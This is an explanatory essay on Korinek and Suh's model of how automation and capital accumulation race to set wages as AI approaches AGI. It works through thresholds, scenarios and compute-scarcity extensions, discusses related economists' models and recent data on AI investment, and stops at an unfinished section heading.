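# The race between automation and capital accumulation in Korinek and Suh's model of the transition to AGI

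## How automation and capital set the wage in the model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can perform every task people can perform. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens to output and wages as machines approach that point. They describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, which tends to lower the wage, while new machines, buildings and computers make the remaining human work more valuable, which tends to raise it. The popular summary of the paper, that wages fall only when automation outpaces capital accumulation, is correct for partial automation in the basic model but does not hold in general.

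The idea that machines replace labor task by task, which requires more capital, comes from Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). It has a corollary, also from Zeira, that Nakamura and Zeira spell out in *Automation and Unemployment* (2018): labor in the remaining tasks becomes more valuable because it works alongside more capital. Korinek and Suh also build on Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), in which machines take over a moving range of tasks while innovation keeps creating new tasks for people, but they leave out the new tasks.

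### Tasks, machines and output

Korinek and Suh leave out new tasks because they divide work into much smaller pieces than a job description does. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and grading problem sets. At that level, they argue, innovation only recombines old elements. Prompt engineering is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before chatbots existed. The assumption matters because it means that the share of work that machines can perform can only grow. Nakamura and Zeira, who let new labor tasks arrive continually, find that unemployment caused by automation shrinks toward zero. But they assume from the start that labor keeps a positive share of output, so their result does not settle whether new tasks would protect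 workers from AGI.

The small tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the amount of compute (computing power) a machine needs to perform them. Walking over uneven ground, which people find effortless, takes far more compute than adding two numbers. The automation frontier is the highest complexity that machines can handle at a given time, and the automated share, written Φ, is the fraction of all tasks below it. The frontier grows at a fixed exponential rate, modeled on Moore's law, the observation that chip performance doubles about every two years. How quickly Φ rises then depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity. Nobody knows that distribution, and the paper's four simulated scenarios differ mainly in what they assume about it.

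Below the frontier, one unit of capital does exactly as much of a task as one unit of labor. Above it, only labor will do. "Capital" covers everything productive that people can build and accumulate, from robots and power plants to data centers, and in the basic model it moves freely from one task to another. Firms combine all the tasks into final output, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, so that tasks are complements and a shortage in one of them holds back the whole. (Nakamura and Zeira need an elasticity above 1, because otherwise producers in their model would not adopt every new task.)

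As long as people do only the unautomated tasks, output is

Y = A · [ K^((σ−1)/σ) · Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1−Φ)^(1/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the general level of productivity. With σ = 0.5, the value in the paper's simulations, the formula becomes much friendlier:

Y = A / [ Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L ]

The bracket contains one term for the automated tasks and one for the human tasks, and output falls when either term grows. More capital shrinks only the term for the automated tasks.

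### When labor is scarce and when it is not

The formula holds only while labor is scarce, and a short derivation shows when that is. All tasks enter production symmetrically, so firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and labor evenly over the rest. Each automated task receives K/Φ units of capital and each human task receives L/(1−Φ) units of labor. Competitive firms pay each factor what its last unit adds to output, and the ratio of the wage to the return on a unit of capital works out as the ratio of those two quantities, raised to the power 1/σ. A unit of labor therefore earns more than a unit of capital exactly when K/Φ exceeds L/(1−Φ). Rearranged, the condition is

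K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

The economy is in the labor-scarce region when capital per unit of labor exceeds a boundary that rises with the share of tasks automated. The boundary is one unit of capital per unit of labor when half of all tasks are automated, nine units when 90 percent are, and ninety-nine when 99 percent are.

If the condition fails, keeping all workers on human tasks would give each of those tasks more input than each automated task gets. Firms therefore gain by moving some workers back to tasks that machines can already do, until total input, K + L, is spread evenly across all tasks. Output is then A(K + L), and labor and capital each earn A per unit. In this interchangeable region, one more worker adds as much output as one more machine. The wage collapse is the fall of the wage to A, which is low but not zero.

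The boundary condition does not depend on the elasticity σ. Even if tasks are very strong complements and some still require a human, labor loses its premium once there are too many workers for the remaining human tasks. So indispensable human work is not enough by itself to support the wage, even if some always remains.

The wage floor depends on a restrictive assumption. A task's complexity determines when machines can take it over, but every automated task then needs the same capital per unit of work, however much compute it took to automate. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) instead lets the compute required differ by task. The wage of workers who compete with machines then settles at the value of the compute needed to replicate them, which may be small or large. Korinek and Suh's floor is best read as the same idea, with the capital needed to replicate a worker fixed at one unit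 for everybody.

### Why the wage rises first and then falls

If capital stays fixed while the frontier advances, each further automated task in the labor-scarce region affects the wage in two ways. The productivity effect raises the wage because plentiful capital takes over a task that scarce labor had been doing, which increases output and makes the human tasks that complement this output more valuable. The displacement effect lowers the wage because the workers from that task move into the remaining human tasks, where each additional worker adds less.

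The balance between the productivity gain and displacement shifts as automation proceeds. Early on, capital is concentrated in a few tasks and labor is spread across many, so automating one more task yields a large gain, and the displaced workers can move to many other tasks. As the same capital is spread over more tasks, the gain shrinks, falling to zero at the edge of the region where capital and labor are interchangeable. Displacement also worsens, because the workers from each newly automated task must move into a smaller set of remaining tasks. The wage therefore starts at A when no tasks are automated, rises, and then falls back to A.

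Korinek and Suh set σ = 0.5, A = 0.5, L = 1, K = 4.6 and Φ = 0.608. The units are arbitrary, so only proportions are meaningful. With these values, the formulas give output of 2.14, a wage of 1.40 and a return of 0.16 on each unit of capital, and labor receives about 66 percent of output. Capital per worker is 4.6, well above the boundary value of 1.55, so the economy is in the labor-scarce region.

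The following calculations use the paper's formulas and hold capital at 4.6. The wage peaks at 1.417 when the automated share of tasks is about 0.58, slightly below the starting share of 0.608. At the starting share, automating one more percentage point of all tasks raises the wage by about 4.4 percent through productivity and lowers it by about 5.1 percent through displacement, a net loss of roughly 0.7 percent. At an automated share of 0.30, the gain would be 5.0 percent and the loss 2.9 percent. At 0.75, the gain would be 1.9 percent and the loss 8.0 percent. The wage reaches its floor of 0.5 at an automated share of 0.82, when 18 percent of tasks still cannot be automated. Between the starting share and that point, output rises by almost a third, from 2.14 to 2.80, while the wage falls by nearly two thirds.

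Korinek and Suh chose the starting share of automated tasks and the starting capital to reproduce a labor share of 66 percent; they did not measure how many tasks machines can perform. Other combinations fit equally well. With 70 percent of tasks automated and capital of about 10.4, labor would still receive 66 percent of output, but the economy would be just before its peak. The chosen starting point is therefore not evidence that today's economy has passed its peak, although the hump itself appears under other starting points too.

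The fall can be much more abrupt than in this example. In another of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, there are ten units of capital per worker and σ = 0.2, which makes tasks much stronger complements. The wage rises steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks. Once they do about 83 percent, it starts to fall, dropping by about 85 percent and reaching the floor when ten elevenths of tasks (about 91 percent) are automated. Strong complementarity makes labor very valuable while it is the bottleneck, so the wage has further to fall. Rising wages late in the process would therefore be poor evidence that automation is harmless.

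### How much capital it takes to hold the wage

Automation also encourages capital accumulation, because it raises the return on capital throughout the labor-scarce region and a higher return gives households a reason to save. The table uses the paper's formulas, with the other parameters unchanged, to show how much capital would keep the wage at its starting level of 1.40 as the automated share grows.

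| Automated share (Φ) | Wage if capital stays at 4.6 | Capital above which labor is scarce | Capital needed for a wage of 1.40 | Multiple of starting capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.608 | 1.40 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 1.17 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 9.0 | 16.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 99 | 167 | 36 |

Moving from 61 to 70 percent automation requires only a fifth more capital to keep the wage from falling, because the productivity effect offsets most of the downward pressure on it. Beyond about 80 percent, the capital required roughly doubles each time the share of tasks left to people halves, so going from 90 to 99 percent takes a tenfold increase. At 100 percent, no amount of capital is enough, because the wage equals A regardless of the capital stock.

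More capital than in the table would raise the wage, possibly by a lot. Korinek and Suh prove that when a household plans its saving optimally and starts without excess capital, the wage stays between two limits. The lower limit is the wage if capital stays fixed. The upper limit is the wage if capital adjusts instantly until its return falls to the minimum savers accept, which is 0.14 with the paper's discount and depreciation rates. At an automated share of 0.80, the limits are 0.62, less than half of today's wage, and about 4.16, almost three times today's wage. Where the wage falls between them depends on how fast capital accumulates.

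Korinek and Suh also express the race as a saving rate, the share of output that must go into new capital at a given moment to keep the wage constant. The wage rises if the economy saves more than this and falls if it saves less. The required rate is the product of several factors. It increases with the amount by which displacement exceeds the productivity effect, the ratio of capital to output, the number of tasks at the frontier relative to those already automated, and the speed at which the frontier moves. The ratio of capital to output matters because the change in the wage depends on the percentage growth of capital, and increasing a larger stock by a given percentage takes more output. Before the peak of the hump, the required rate is negative because the productivity effect outweighs displacement, so the economy could let its capital shrink a little without lowering the wage.

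If the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks by 1 percent a year, the formula implies that keeping the wage constant requires net saving of about 0.8 percent of output at the paper's starting point and about 2 percent at 90 percent automation. These figures exclude depreciation, which the derivation sets to zero. With the 10 percent depreciation used in the paper's simulations, replacing worn-out capital takes 21.5 percent of output at the starting point, so gross saving there would have to be a little over 22 percent. Required net saving is proportional to the speed of automation, so if the human share shrank by 10 percent a year, it would be 8 percent of output at the start and 20 percent at 90 percent automation. Ordinary saving can easily offset slow automation, but fast automation requires investment to rise beyond what replaces worn-out capital, at a time when households might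 prefer to consume their new wealth.

### A frontier that moves by assumption

Nothing inside the model affects how fast automation advances. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, a later account for policymakers, Korinek (2024) writes that the automation frontier grows "at an exogenous rate". Compute is both the measure of task complexity and a component of capital, but the basic model does not connect these two roles. Automation encourages investment by raising the return on capital, but the frontier would advance at the same pace even if households stopped buying chips.

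Other economists have modeled the missing link. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI and growth, investment in chips, data centers and research produces the compute for training and running AI, and that compute determines what fraction of tasks machines can do. The extra output then pays for more compute. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) instead ties the productivity of capital to accumulated data. Its result is gloomier when tasks are complementary, with long-run wages stagnating even as capital accumulates, because production shifts toward tasks for which data are poor, such as those people perform.

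Korinek and Suh's basic model does not link capital accumulation to the pace of automation, which affects what one can infer from it about saving. In the model, as long as labor is scarce and machines cannot do some tasks, more capital always helps workers because it raises the value of their tasks without changing the number of tasks. If some of the new capital is compute that also advances the automation frontier, the same investment raises the value of workers' remaining tasks but takes others away. Whether the wage rises then depends on how much additional automation each unit of compute produces, which the basic model does not include.

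## Steady automation without end, and automation of every task

With the pace of automation taken as given, the long-run wage depends on whether the tasks that only people can do ever run out. If human work has no maximum complexity, some tasks always lie beyond the automation frontier, and wages can grow forever as long as capital accumulates fast enough and no fixed resource limits growth. If there is a maximum, the frontier eventually passes it, and the wage then no longer depends on the amount of capital.

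### Three outcomes when some tasks always remain

For the case where task complexity has no maximum, Korinek and Suh assume it follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very complex tasks. The frontier grows exponentially, so the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year. This rate of automation, λg, is the frontier's growth rate, g, multiplied by λ, which measures how thin the tail is.

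If the frontier doubles every two years, as under Moore's law, an automation rate of 1 percent a year means that a tenfold increase in compute automates only about 6 percent of the remaining human tasks. But the compute in leading AI systems had been doubling about every six months in the decade before the paper. With the same distribution of tasks, a frontier moving that fast would raise the automation rate to 4 percent a year. So a thick tail alone does not protect workers. In the NBER version of their abstract, Korinek and Suh make ever-rising wages conditional on automation proceeding "sufficiently slowly", which depends on both the tail and the speed of the frontier.

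How slow is slow enough follows from the ratio of the wage to the return on capital in the labor-scarce region:

wage / return on capital = [ (K/L) / (Φ/(1−Φ)) ]^(1/σ)

The denominator inside the brackets is the boundary below which labor stops being scarce. Once machines do most tasks, the boundary rises at roughly the rate of automation, so wages can keep growing only if capital grows faster than that.

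A unit of capital returns at most A, so in the long run a household expands its capital at a rate of at most (A − ρ − δ)/η, where ρ is its impatience, δ is depreciation and η is its preference for smooth consumption. With the paper's values, this limit is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2, or 18 percent a year. Proposition 7 of the paper compares the rate of automation with this limit. The table gives the results for σ = 0.5, with the labor share in the middle row corrected for an error explained below.

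| Rate of automation per year | Long-run wage growth per year | Long-run labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Twice the rate of automation | Constant, reaching zero at 9% |
| 9% to 18% | Twice the gap between 18% and the rate of automation | Zero |
| Above 18% | None; the wage collapses to A | Zero |

When the automation rate is below 9 percent, the economy has plenty of capital but too few automated tasks to use it on, so faster automation speeds up wage growth. Above 9 percent, capital is scarce and faster automation slows wage growth. Above 18 percent, the automation boundary overtakes the capital stock and labor loses its premium, even though some tasks still require people.

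In the business-as-usual simulation, the share of human tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages and capital income rise roughly together, though the labor share declines slightly. Korinek and Suh point out that this resembles the past century in advanced countries. The resemblance is weak evidence because many other sources of growth could have produced the same 2 percent. The basic model holds productivity A constant, so automation has to account for all growth.

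The labor share would also keep falling long after the simulation ends. The formula in Proposition 7 gives a final level of 57 percent, but it assumes a saving rate of 56 percent of output, which is optimal only when capital returns the full 0.5. With automation this slow, the return would settle at 0.18. A household that took this lower return into account would save 40 percent of output, and the labor share would tend to 40 percent. The growth rates and the two thresholds are the same under either assumption about saving.

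Aghion, Jones and Jones analyzed this kind of steady automation earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), which Korinek and Suh cite as similar to their business-as-usual scenario. In that model, too, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth settles at λg/(1−σ). Labor keeps a share of output because automated goods become abundant and cheap, so spending shifts toward the work people still do. Korinek and Suh focus on what happens when automation moves too fast for capital accumulation to keep up.

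### Rising wages with a vanishing labor share

Suppose the share of human tasks shrinks by 12 percent a year. Capital and output grow by 18 percent a year in the long run, so the ratio of capital to the boundary grows by 6 percent a year. With σ = 0.5, the wage divided by the return on capital equals the square of that ratio. The return has settled at A, so wages grow by 12 percent a year. The number of workers is constant, so total labor income also grows by 12 percent, while output grows by 18 percent. The labor share therefore shrinks by about 6 percent a year and halves roughly every 12 years. After fifty years on this path, wages would be about 400 times as high, output would be about 8,000 times as high, and the labor share would be a twentieth of its earlier level.

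The March 2024 text of Proposition 7 states the opposite for this range of automation rates, namely that the labor share "converges to one". The paper's own appendix contradicts this. With σ = 0.5 and one unit of labor, its expression for the labor share reduces to

labor share = 1 / (1 + Ω), where Ω = (Φ/(1−Φ))² / K

At an automation rate of 12 percent, the squared term grows by 24 percent a year and capital by 18 percent, so Ω grows without limit and the labor share tends to zero. The proposition's formula for slower automation supports this result, since it gives a labor share of exactly zero at 9 percent. If the share were one just above 9 percent, it would have to jump there from zero to one.

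The mistake probably comes from the structure of the proof, which examines a path on which Ω tends to zero and the labor share to one, then rules it out because capital would have to shrink and outgrow automation at the same time. The results for wages are unaffected, but the distribution of income changes. Workers end up with almost none of the income, although their wages rise forever.

*Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) reaches the same combination without technical progress. In its baseline model, machines can already do every task, but firms use them only where they cost less than people. As patient households keep accumulating capital, capital goods become cheaper relative to wages, and firms automate one occupation after another. This happens because an owner can add machines indefinitely, while a worker has only one body and faces diminishing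 returns to skill in any single occupation.

The argument requires what Ray and Mookherjee call self-replication, meaning that machines can produce robots without human help once capital is cheap enough relative to labor. This ties the price of robots to the price of capital, so robots also become cheaper relative to people. Workers can retrain and move to other sectors, which slows the fall in the labor share but stops it only if richer consumers increasingly favor goods that people make. Some wages still grow without limit if there remain essential sectors in which people are productive enough relative to robots, even when displacement is nearly complete. If the cost of changing occupations is also bounded, all wages grow without limit.

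The labor share can stay positive if robot production always needs people, if some sectors cannot be fully automated, or if workers can add skill within one occupation without limit. But Ray and Mookherjee find that directing innovation does not keep it positive. When researchers can improve human, robot and machine productivity equally easily, capital deepening prevents innovation from favoring people.

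Capital accumulation counteracts the effect of automation on wages in Korinek and Suh's model, but in Ray and Mookherjee's model it causes automation. More saving can then raise wages while reducing the labor share, so a falling labor share does not by itself show that capital accumulation has fallen behind automation.

Korinek and Suh assume a single household that does all the work and owns all the machines, so their model does not address how ownership of capital is distributed. Ray and Mookherjee also leave this question open. They do not claim that a falling labor share must make personal incomes more unequal, because inequality also depends on how households divide their investment between financial wealth and skills.

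### How far the thresholds depend on productivity and saving

The figures of 9 and 18 percent depend heavily on A, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5 and list among their standard parameters. A is the yearly output of a unit of capital when machines can do everything, so its value matters here, although elsewhere in economics the level of productivity is often just a choice of units. At 0.5, a machine produces enough in two years to pay for another machine. The table applies the paper's formulas to lower values of A.

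| A | Years for capital to produce its own cost | Automation limits wage growth up to | Wage collapses above | Long-run saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9% | 18% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4% | 8% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.5% | 3% | 65% |

At A = 0.2, wages would still rise forever under business-as-usual automation of 1 percent a year. They would eventually collapse if automation proceeded at 4 percent a year, the rate implied by compute doubling every six months.

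The saving rates are just as demanding. The long-run rate of 56 percent is more than two and a half times the share of output that replaces worn-out capital at the paper's starting point. According to the appendix, avoiding collapse requires the saving rate times A, minus depreciation, to exceed the rate of automation. If households saved 25 percent of output and A were 0.5, the collapse threshold would be 2.5 percent a year instead of 18.

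Today's labor share does not determine which value of A is right. Labor also receives 66 percent of output in an economy with A = 0.2 if machines do about 41 percent of tasks and capital earns the minimum return that savers accept. There the wage starts only about a quarter above its floor, so a collapse would cut it by a fifth, compared with nearly two thirds in the paper's calibration. A lower A therefore makes the collapse easier to trigger but much milder.

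### When machines can do every task

The assumption that human tasks have no maximum complexity is hard to take literally. Human brains have finite computing capacity, which is why Korinek and Suh also consider a maximum. An endless tail of tasks makes more sense if it represents work that people reserve for themselves by law or custom.

Korinek and Suh base the dates in their two AGI scenarios on an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In the baseline scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years, and in the aggressive scenario after five. The human share of tasks starts at 39 percent and falls in a straight line, by about 2 percentage points a year in the baseline scenario and 8 in the aggressive one.

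When the share of tasks not yet automated falls to zero in a straight line, the percentage rate of automation keeps rising, because the same yearly loss is taken from a smaller remaining share. In the 20-year scenario, the rate starts at 5 percent a year and passes 9 percent around year 9 and 18 percent around year 14. In the five-year scenario, it starts at 20 percent. The thresholds of Proposition 7 are only a rough guide here, because they describe the long run under a different distribution, but they show why capital has so little time to respond.

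In the 20-year simulation, wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do every task. In the five-year simulation, they collapse after about three years, when roughly 16 percent of tasks still require a person. If capital stayed at its starting level, the economy would reach the boundary after 2.7 years, so accumulation delays the collapse by only months. In both simulations, the wage ends at 0.5, down from 1.40, while output growth approaches 18 percent a year. That growth rate comes from the same formula as the capital speed limit and would be 3 percent with A = 0.2.

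Before full automation, faster saving could have prevented the collapse. By Proposition 5 of the paper, the wage cannot exceed the level it would reach if capital adjusted instantly. At that upper limit, capital is so cheap that automated tasks cost firms very little, and competition passes the cost savings on to labor, the scarce input. Under the paper's formulas, the limit rises to 13.7 when machines can do 90 percent of tasks and to more than 1,100 at 99 percent. Reaching the limit at 99 percent would take about 8,900 units of capital, nearly 2,000 times the starting stock, so no actual economy would follow the upper limit for long.

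When 100 percent of tasks are automated, the upper limit drops to 0.5. No tasks remain that only humans can do, so more capital can't raise the value of human work, and another worker adds A to output whether the economy has ten machines or ten million. The wage on the date of full automation is the same whether households are patient or impatient, and whether or not they foresee that date. Korinek's slides in the Joint Vienna Institute's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) describe labor as changing from the bottleneck of the industrial age to something reproducible in the age of AI.

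The popular summary of the paper therefore conflates two causes of wage collapse. In the simulations, wages fall early because capital accumulates too slowly, and more saving would have delayed the fall. At full automation, wages fall even if capital has been far ahead of the boundary until then.

How tasks combine in production determines whether the collapse requires machines to do every task. Korinek and Suh treat all tasks as equally necessary complements, so even a very small set of human tasks can support a high wage if capital is abundant enough. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work exclusively to people. Output still becomes linear in compute and labor, and the labor share still tends to zero. Exclusively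 human work therefore supports the wage as it does in Korinek and Suh's model only if the rest of the economy cannot grow without it.

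## A sudden wave of automation when compute is scarce

In the fourth scenario that Korinek and Suh simulate, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks quickly at first, then by only about 1 percent a year, and never reaches zero. This could happen if AI took over most cognitive work within a few years while law or custom kept other tasks for people. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year AGI scenario, because the economy has too little capital for so many automated tasks. But capital keeps growing after automation slows, and around year 9 there is enough of it to make labor scarce again. Wages then rise above the floor and continue to grow.

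If the collapse comes after about three years, as in the five-year scenario, workers spend roughly six years at the floor. How long they wait for labor to become scarce again depends on how much work the wave automates, which the paper doesn't specify, and on how fast capital grows. By a rough calculation, capital growing at the model's long-run rate of 18 percent a year quadruples in about eight years, which is enough to make labor scarce again if people still do a little over 5 percent of tasks. If they do only 1 percent, the wait is about 17 years. With A = 0.2 instead of 0.5, capital grows by 3 percent a year and takes 46 years to quadruple, so the collapse could last a worker's whole career.

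### Capital that cannot change tasks

In this scenario, as in the basic model, capital moves freely between tasks, as if a delivery van could become a rack of AI chips. Korinek and Suh drop this assumption in an extension with task-specific capital, which works on only one task. Their main example is compute, but they also include the effort firms put into reorganizing around a new technology. If automation is slow and steady, the restriction makes no difference, because households can build the right capital as each task becomes automatable. After a sudden advance, machines could do the newly automatable tasks, but nobody has built them yet, so people keep doing the work at the old wage.

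Proposition 13 of the paper describes what happens as compute accumulates. The table is calculated from the paper's formulas and the basic model's starting values. In it, another 20 percent of all tasks become automatable at once, which raises the automatable share from 0.608 to 0.808. Older capital stays at 4.6 units until the last row, where total capital is 8.4.

| Compute for the new tasks | Wage | Return on a unit of compute | Return on a unit of older capital | Output |
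|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 2.14 |
| 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 3.21 |
| 1.51 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 3.48 |
| 2.08 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 4.36 |

At first, a unit of compute replaces one worker on the newly automated tasks and earns what that worker earned, nearly nine times the return on older capital. All new investment therefore goes into compute. Each unit pushes workers into the 19 percent of tasks that still require a person, and the wage falls until no workers remain on the newly automated tasks, at 1.04 units of compute. After that, more compute only makes those tasks cheaper, which raises the value of the human tasks that complement them. At 1.51 units, compute earns no more than other capital, and investment spreads across all automated tasks. The wage regains its starting level once total capital has grown by about 83 percent.

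If capital could move freely, the wage would drop at once from 1.40 to 0.58. Specific capital makes the fall slower and smaller, because machines displace workers only as new ones are built. A steady wage just after a breakthrough is therefore weak evidence that workers are safe.

Proposition 13 implicitly assumes that the wave is not too large. With these starting values, if more than about 26 percent of all tasks became automatable at once, too few human tasks would remain to employ every worker at a premium. The wage would then fall to 0.5 as compute accumulated, and it would not recover until there was much more capital, as in the fourth scenario.

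### Whether compute keeps pace

Korinek and Suh regard scarce compute as temporary, though they acknowledge that ending the scarcity may take a long time. High returns on compute attract investment in more chips and chip factories, and the new supply then lowers those returns.

Recent investment supports the view that supply responds. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In October 2026, it reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Data-center capital spending rose 57 percent to $726 billion in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group figures reported by Claw Times, and should pass $1 trillion in 2026, three years earlier than forecasters had expected a year before. Technology companies don't have to pay for all of this themselves, because pension funds, infrastructure investors and structured-finance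 vehicles now hold claims on data centers. Columbia Business School notes that this lets construction outgrow the companies' own balance sheets but also makes the risk harder to see.

None of these figures compares compute with automation, since the same chips can also advance the automation frontier. Spending is harder still to interpret because it rises with chip and memory prices, even if the quantity of compute does not rise.

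The opposing view is that software can improve suddenly, while the physical equipment it needs takes years to build. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, stresses that the boom relies on physical infrastructure, including data centers, power infrastructure, cooling systems and specialized chips. Epoch AI found that growth in new computing capacity has also slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023, although the signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant.

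Memory is clearly scarce. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. AI companies can therefore outbid other buyers, but their orders are also straining supply. It is less clear that electricity is scarce. The record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and OpenAI's computing fleet grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A lack of power has therefore not stopped the largest builders so far, though they might have built faster with more of it.

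Companies also have to commit money long before the compute exists. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. These commitments reflect what Anthropic expects to need rather than capacity already installed, and they depend on revenue it has yet to earn.

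Chip rental prices come closest to measuring the return on compute in the table. That return should be very high while compute is scarce and fall as compute catches up with automation. The late-2026 prices give no clear signal. In mid-October, Nvidia's H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In the last week of November, the newer B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 while the B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (2026) described a sudden surplus of servers. A lasting fall in rents could mean that compute had caught up with automation, but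 it could also mean that newer chips had made older ones less attractive or that demand for AI had weakened. Calculating a return from a rent also requires the chip's price and useful life.

The best-known measure of progress in automation is the length of tasks that AI can complete. The evaluation group METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the length of task leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is faster than the nine-month doubling of new compute, but it doesn't show that automation is ahead. METR measured task length by how long human experts take, mostly on software tasks. This does not measure what share of the economy's tasks machines can do or how many chips it would take to do them everywhere.

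### Whether scarce compute protects human work

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024) that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. An hour of compute spent on one job is unavailable for another, so firms will use compute where its advantage over people is greatest and hire people for the rest. This is the principle of comparative advantage from trade theory. The first row of the table fits this argument, since people keep the new tasks as long as compute is missing. But the scarcity also gives compute its highest return in that row, which makes it profitable to build more compute and end the scarcity that protects workers.

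Matthew Barnett replied in *AGI Could Drive Wages Below Subsistence Level* (2025), published by Epoch AI, that comparative advantage lets people gain from trade but doesn't guarantee that their wages will stay above any particular level. If AI workers multiply faster than the other inputs to production, each additional worker, human or machine, adds less output.

In Restrepo's model, people and machines do not simply specialize, and the wage settles at the value of the compute that could replace the worker. If machines did one set of essential tasks and people did the other, the machines' output would grow with compute while the people's stayed fixed, and the economy could not keep growing without more of both. So some compute goes into the human tasks as well, and from then on the cost of compute determines what that work is worth. Similarly, in trade theory, a country much larger than its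 trading partner may produce both goods and set their relative price, while only the smaller country specializes.

At $2.74 per H100-hour, for instance, a wage of $30 an hour can last only if automating an hour of the work takes at least 11 H100-hours, ignoring other costs. Better algorithms lower the wage by reducing the compute required. The same limit applies to tasks that firms leave to people, because firms do so only where human work costs less than the compute.

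Restrepo is nevertheless more optimistic about total wages, which in his model cannot fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least as much. But that earlier level is for an economy with no compute or other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers without capital earn 0.5 each, which is exactly the wage floor, so Restrepo's result still allows wages to fall from 1.40 to 0.5. People in a zone without AGI would have to do without today's machines or rent them from owners who could earn more elsewhere.

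The same difference explains an apparent conflict over the transition. Restrepo finds that if compute is the bottleneck, total wages rise throughout, although some workers lose ground temporarily when machines take over their tasks. In the table, the wage falls by 46 percent as the first 1.04 units of compute arrive. Restrepo's economy has only two inputs, so any gain that does not go to the owners of compute goes to workers. With older capital as a third input, its owners can take the gain instead. Their income rises from 0.73 to 1.66, which is more than workers lose. If algorithms are the bottleneck and compute is plentiful, wages in Restrepo's model can drop suddenly, much as they do in Korinek and Suh's model when capital moves freely.

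### Compute in place of other capital

We have so far assumed that compute adds to the capital that people already work with. The economist Paul Krugman argues that in the United States it is replacing that capital. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), he finds that investment in information processing and software has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while the share of all other investment has fallen. This is mainly because borrowing by AI companies pushes up interest rates. Higher rates hurt investment in housing and factories more than investment in chips, which lose their value quickly in any case. Data centers also compete with other industries for electricity and memory.

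Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026) estimates the effect on workers. A 200-megawatt data center costs about $8.2 billion, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of fixed capital, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. Krugman calculates from this that the capital will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it otherwise would. He predicts slower wage growth and conceivably falling real wages (*AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, 2026), not ten million more unemployed.

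When all new investment goes into compute, nobody replaces older capital as it wears out. Suppose total investment only matches depreciation, at the paper's rate of 10 percent a year, and all of it goes into compute. Under Korinek and Suh's formulas, compute then reaches 1.04 units after about two and a half years. By then, older capital has shrunk from 4.6 to about 3.6 units, and the wage is 0.57 instead of the 0.76 in the table. Capital that cannot move still wears out, and the investment that would have replaced it can go into compute instead, so crowding out removes the protection that specific capital seemed to offer.

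Krugman's employment figures are less convincing than the investment figures. Few people work in a power station either, but its electricity raises the productivity of millions of others, and compute may do the same wherever it complements human work. The investment figures have a limit too, since some of the fall in other investment during an AI boom may have other causes. Crowding out is also not inevitable. Other investment rose during the technology boom of the 1990s, mainly because large sums came in from abroad, though Krugman sees no such inflow now.

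### When a resource cannot be expanded

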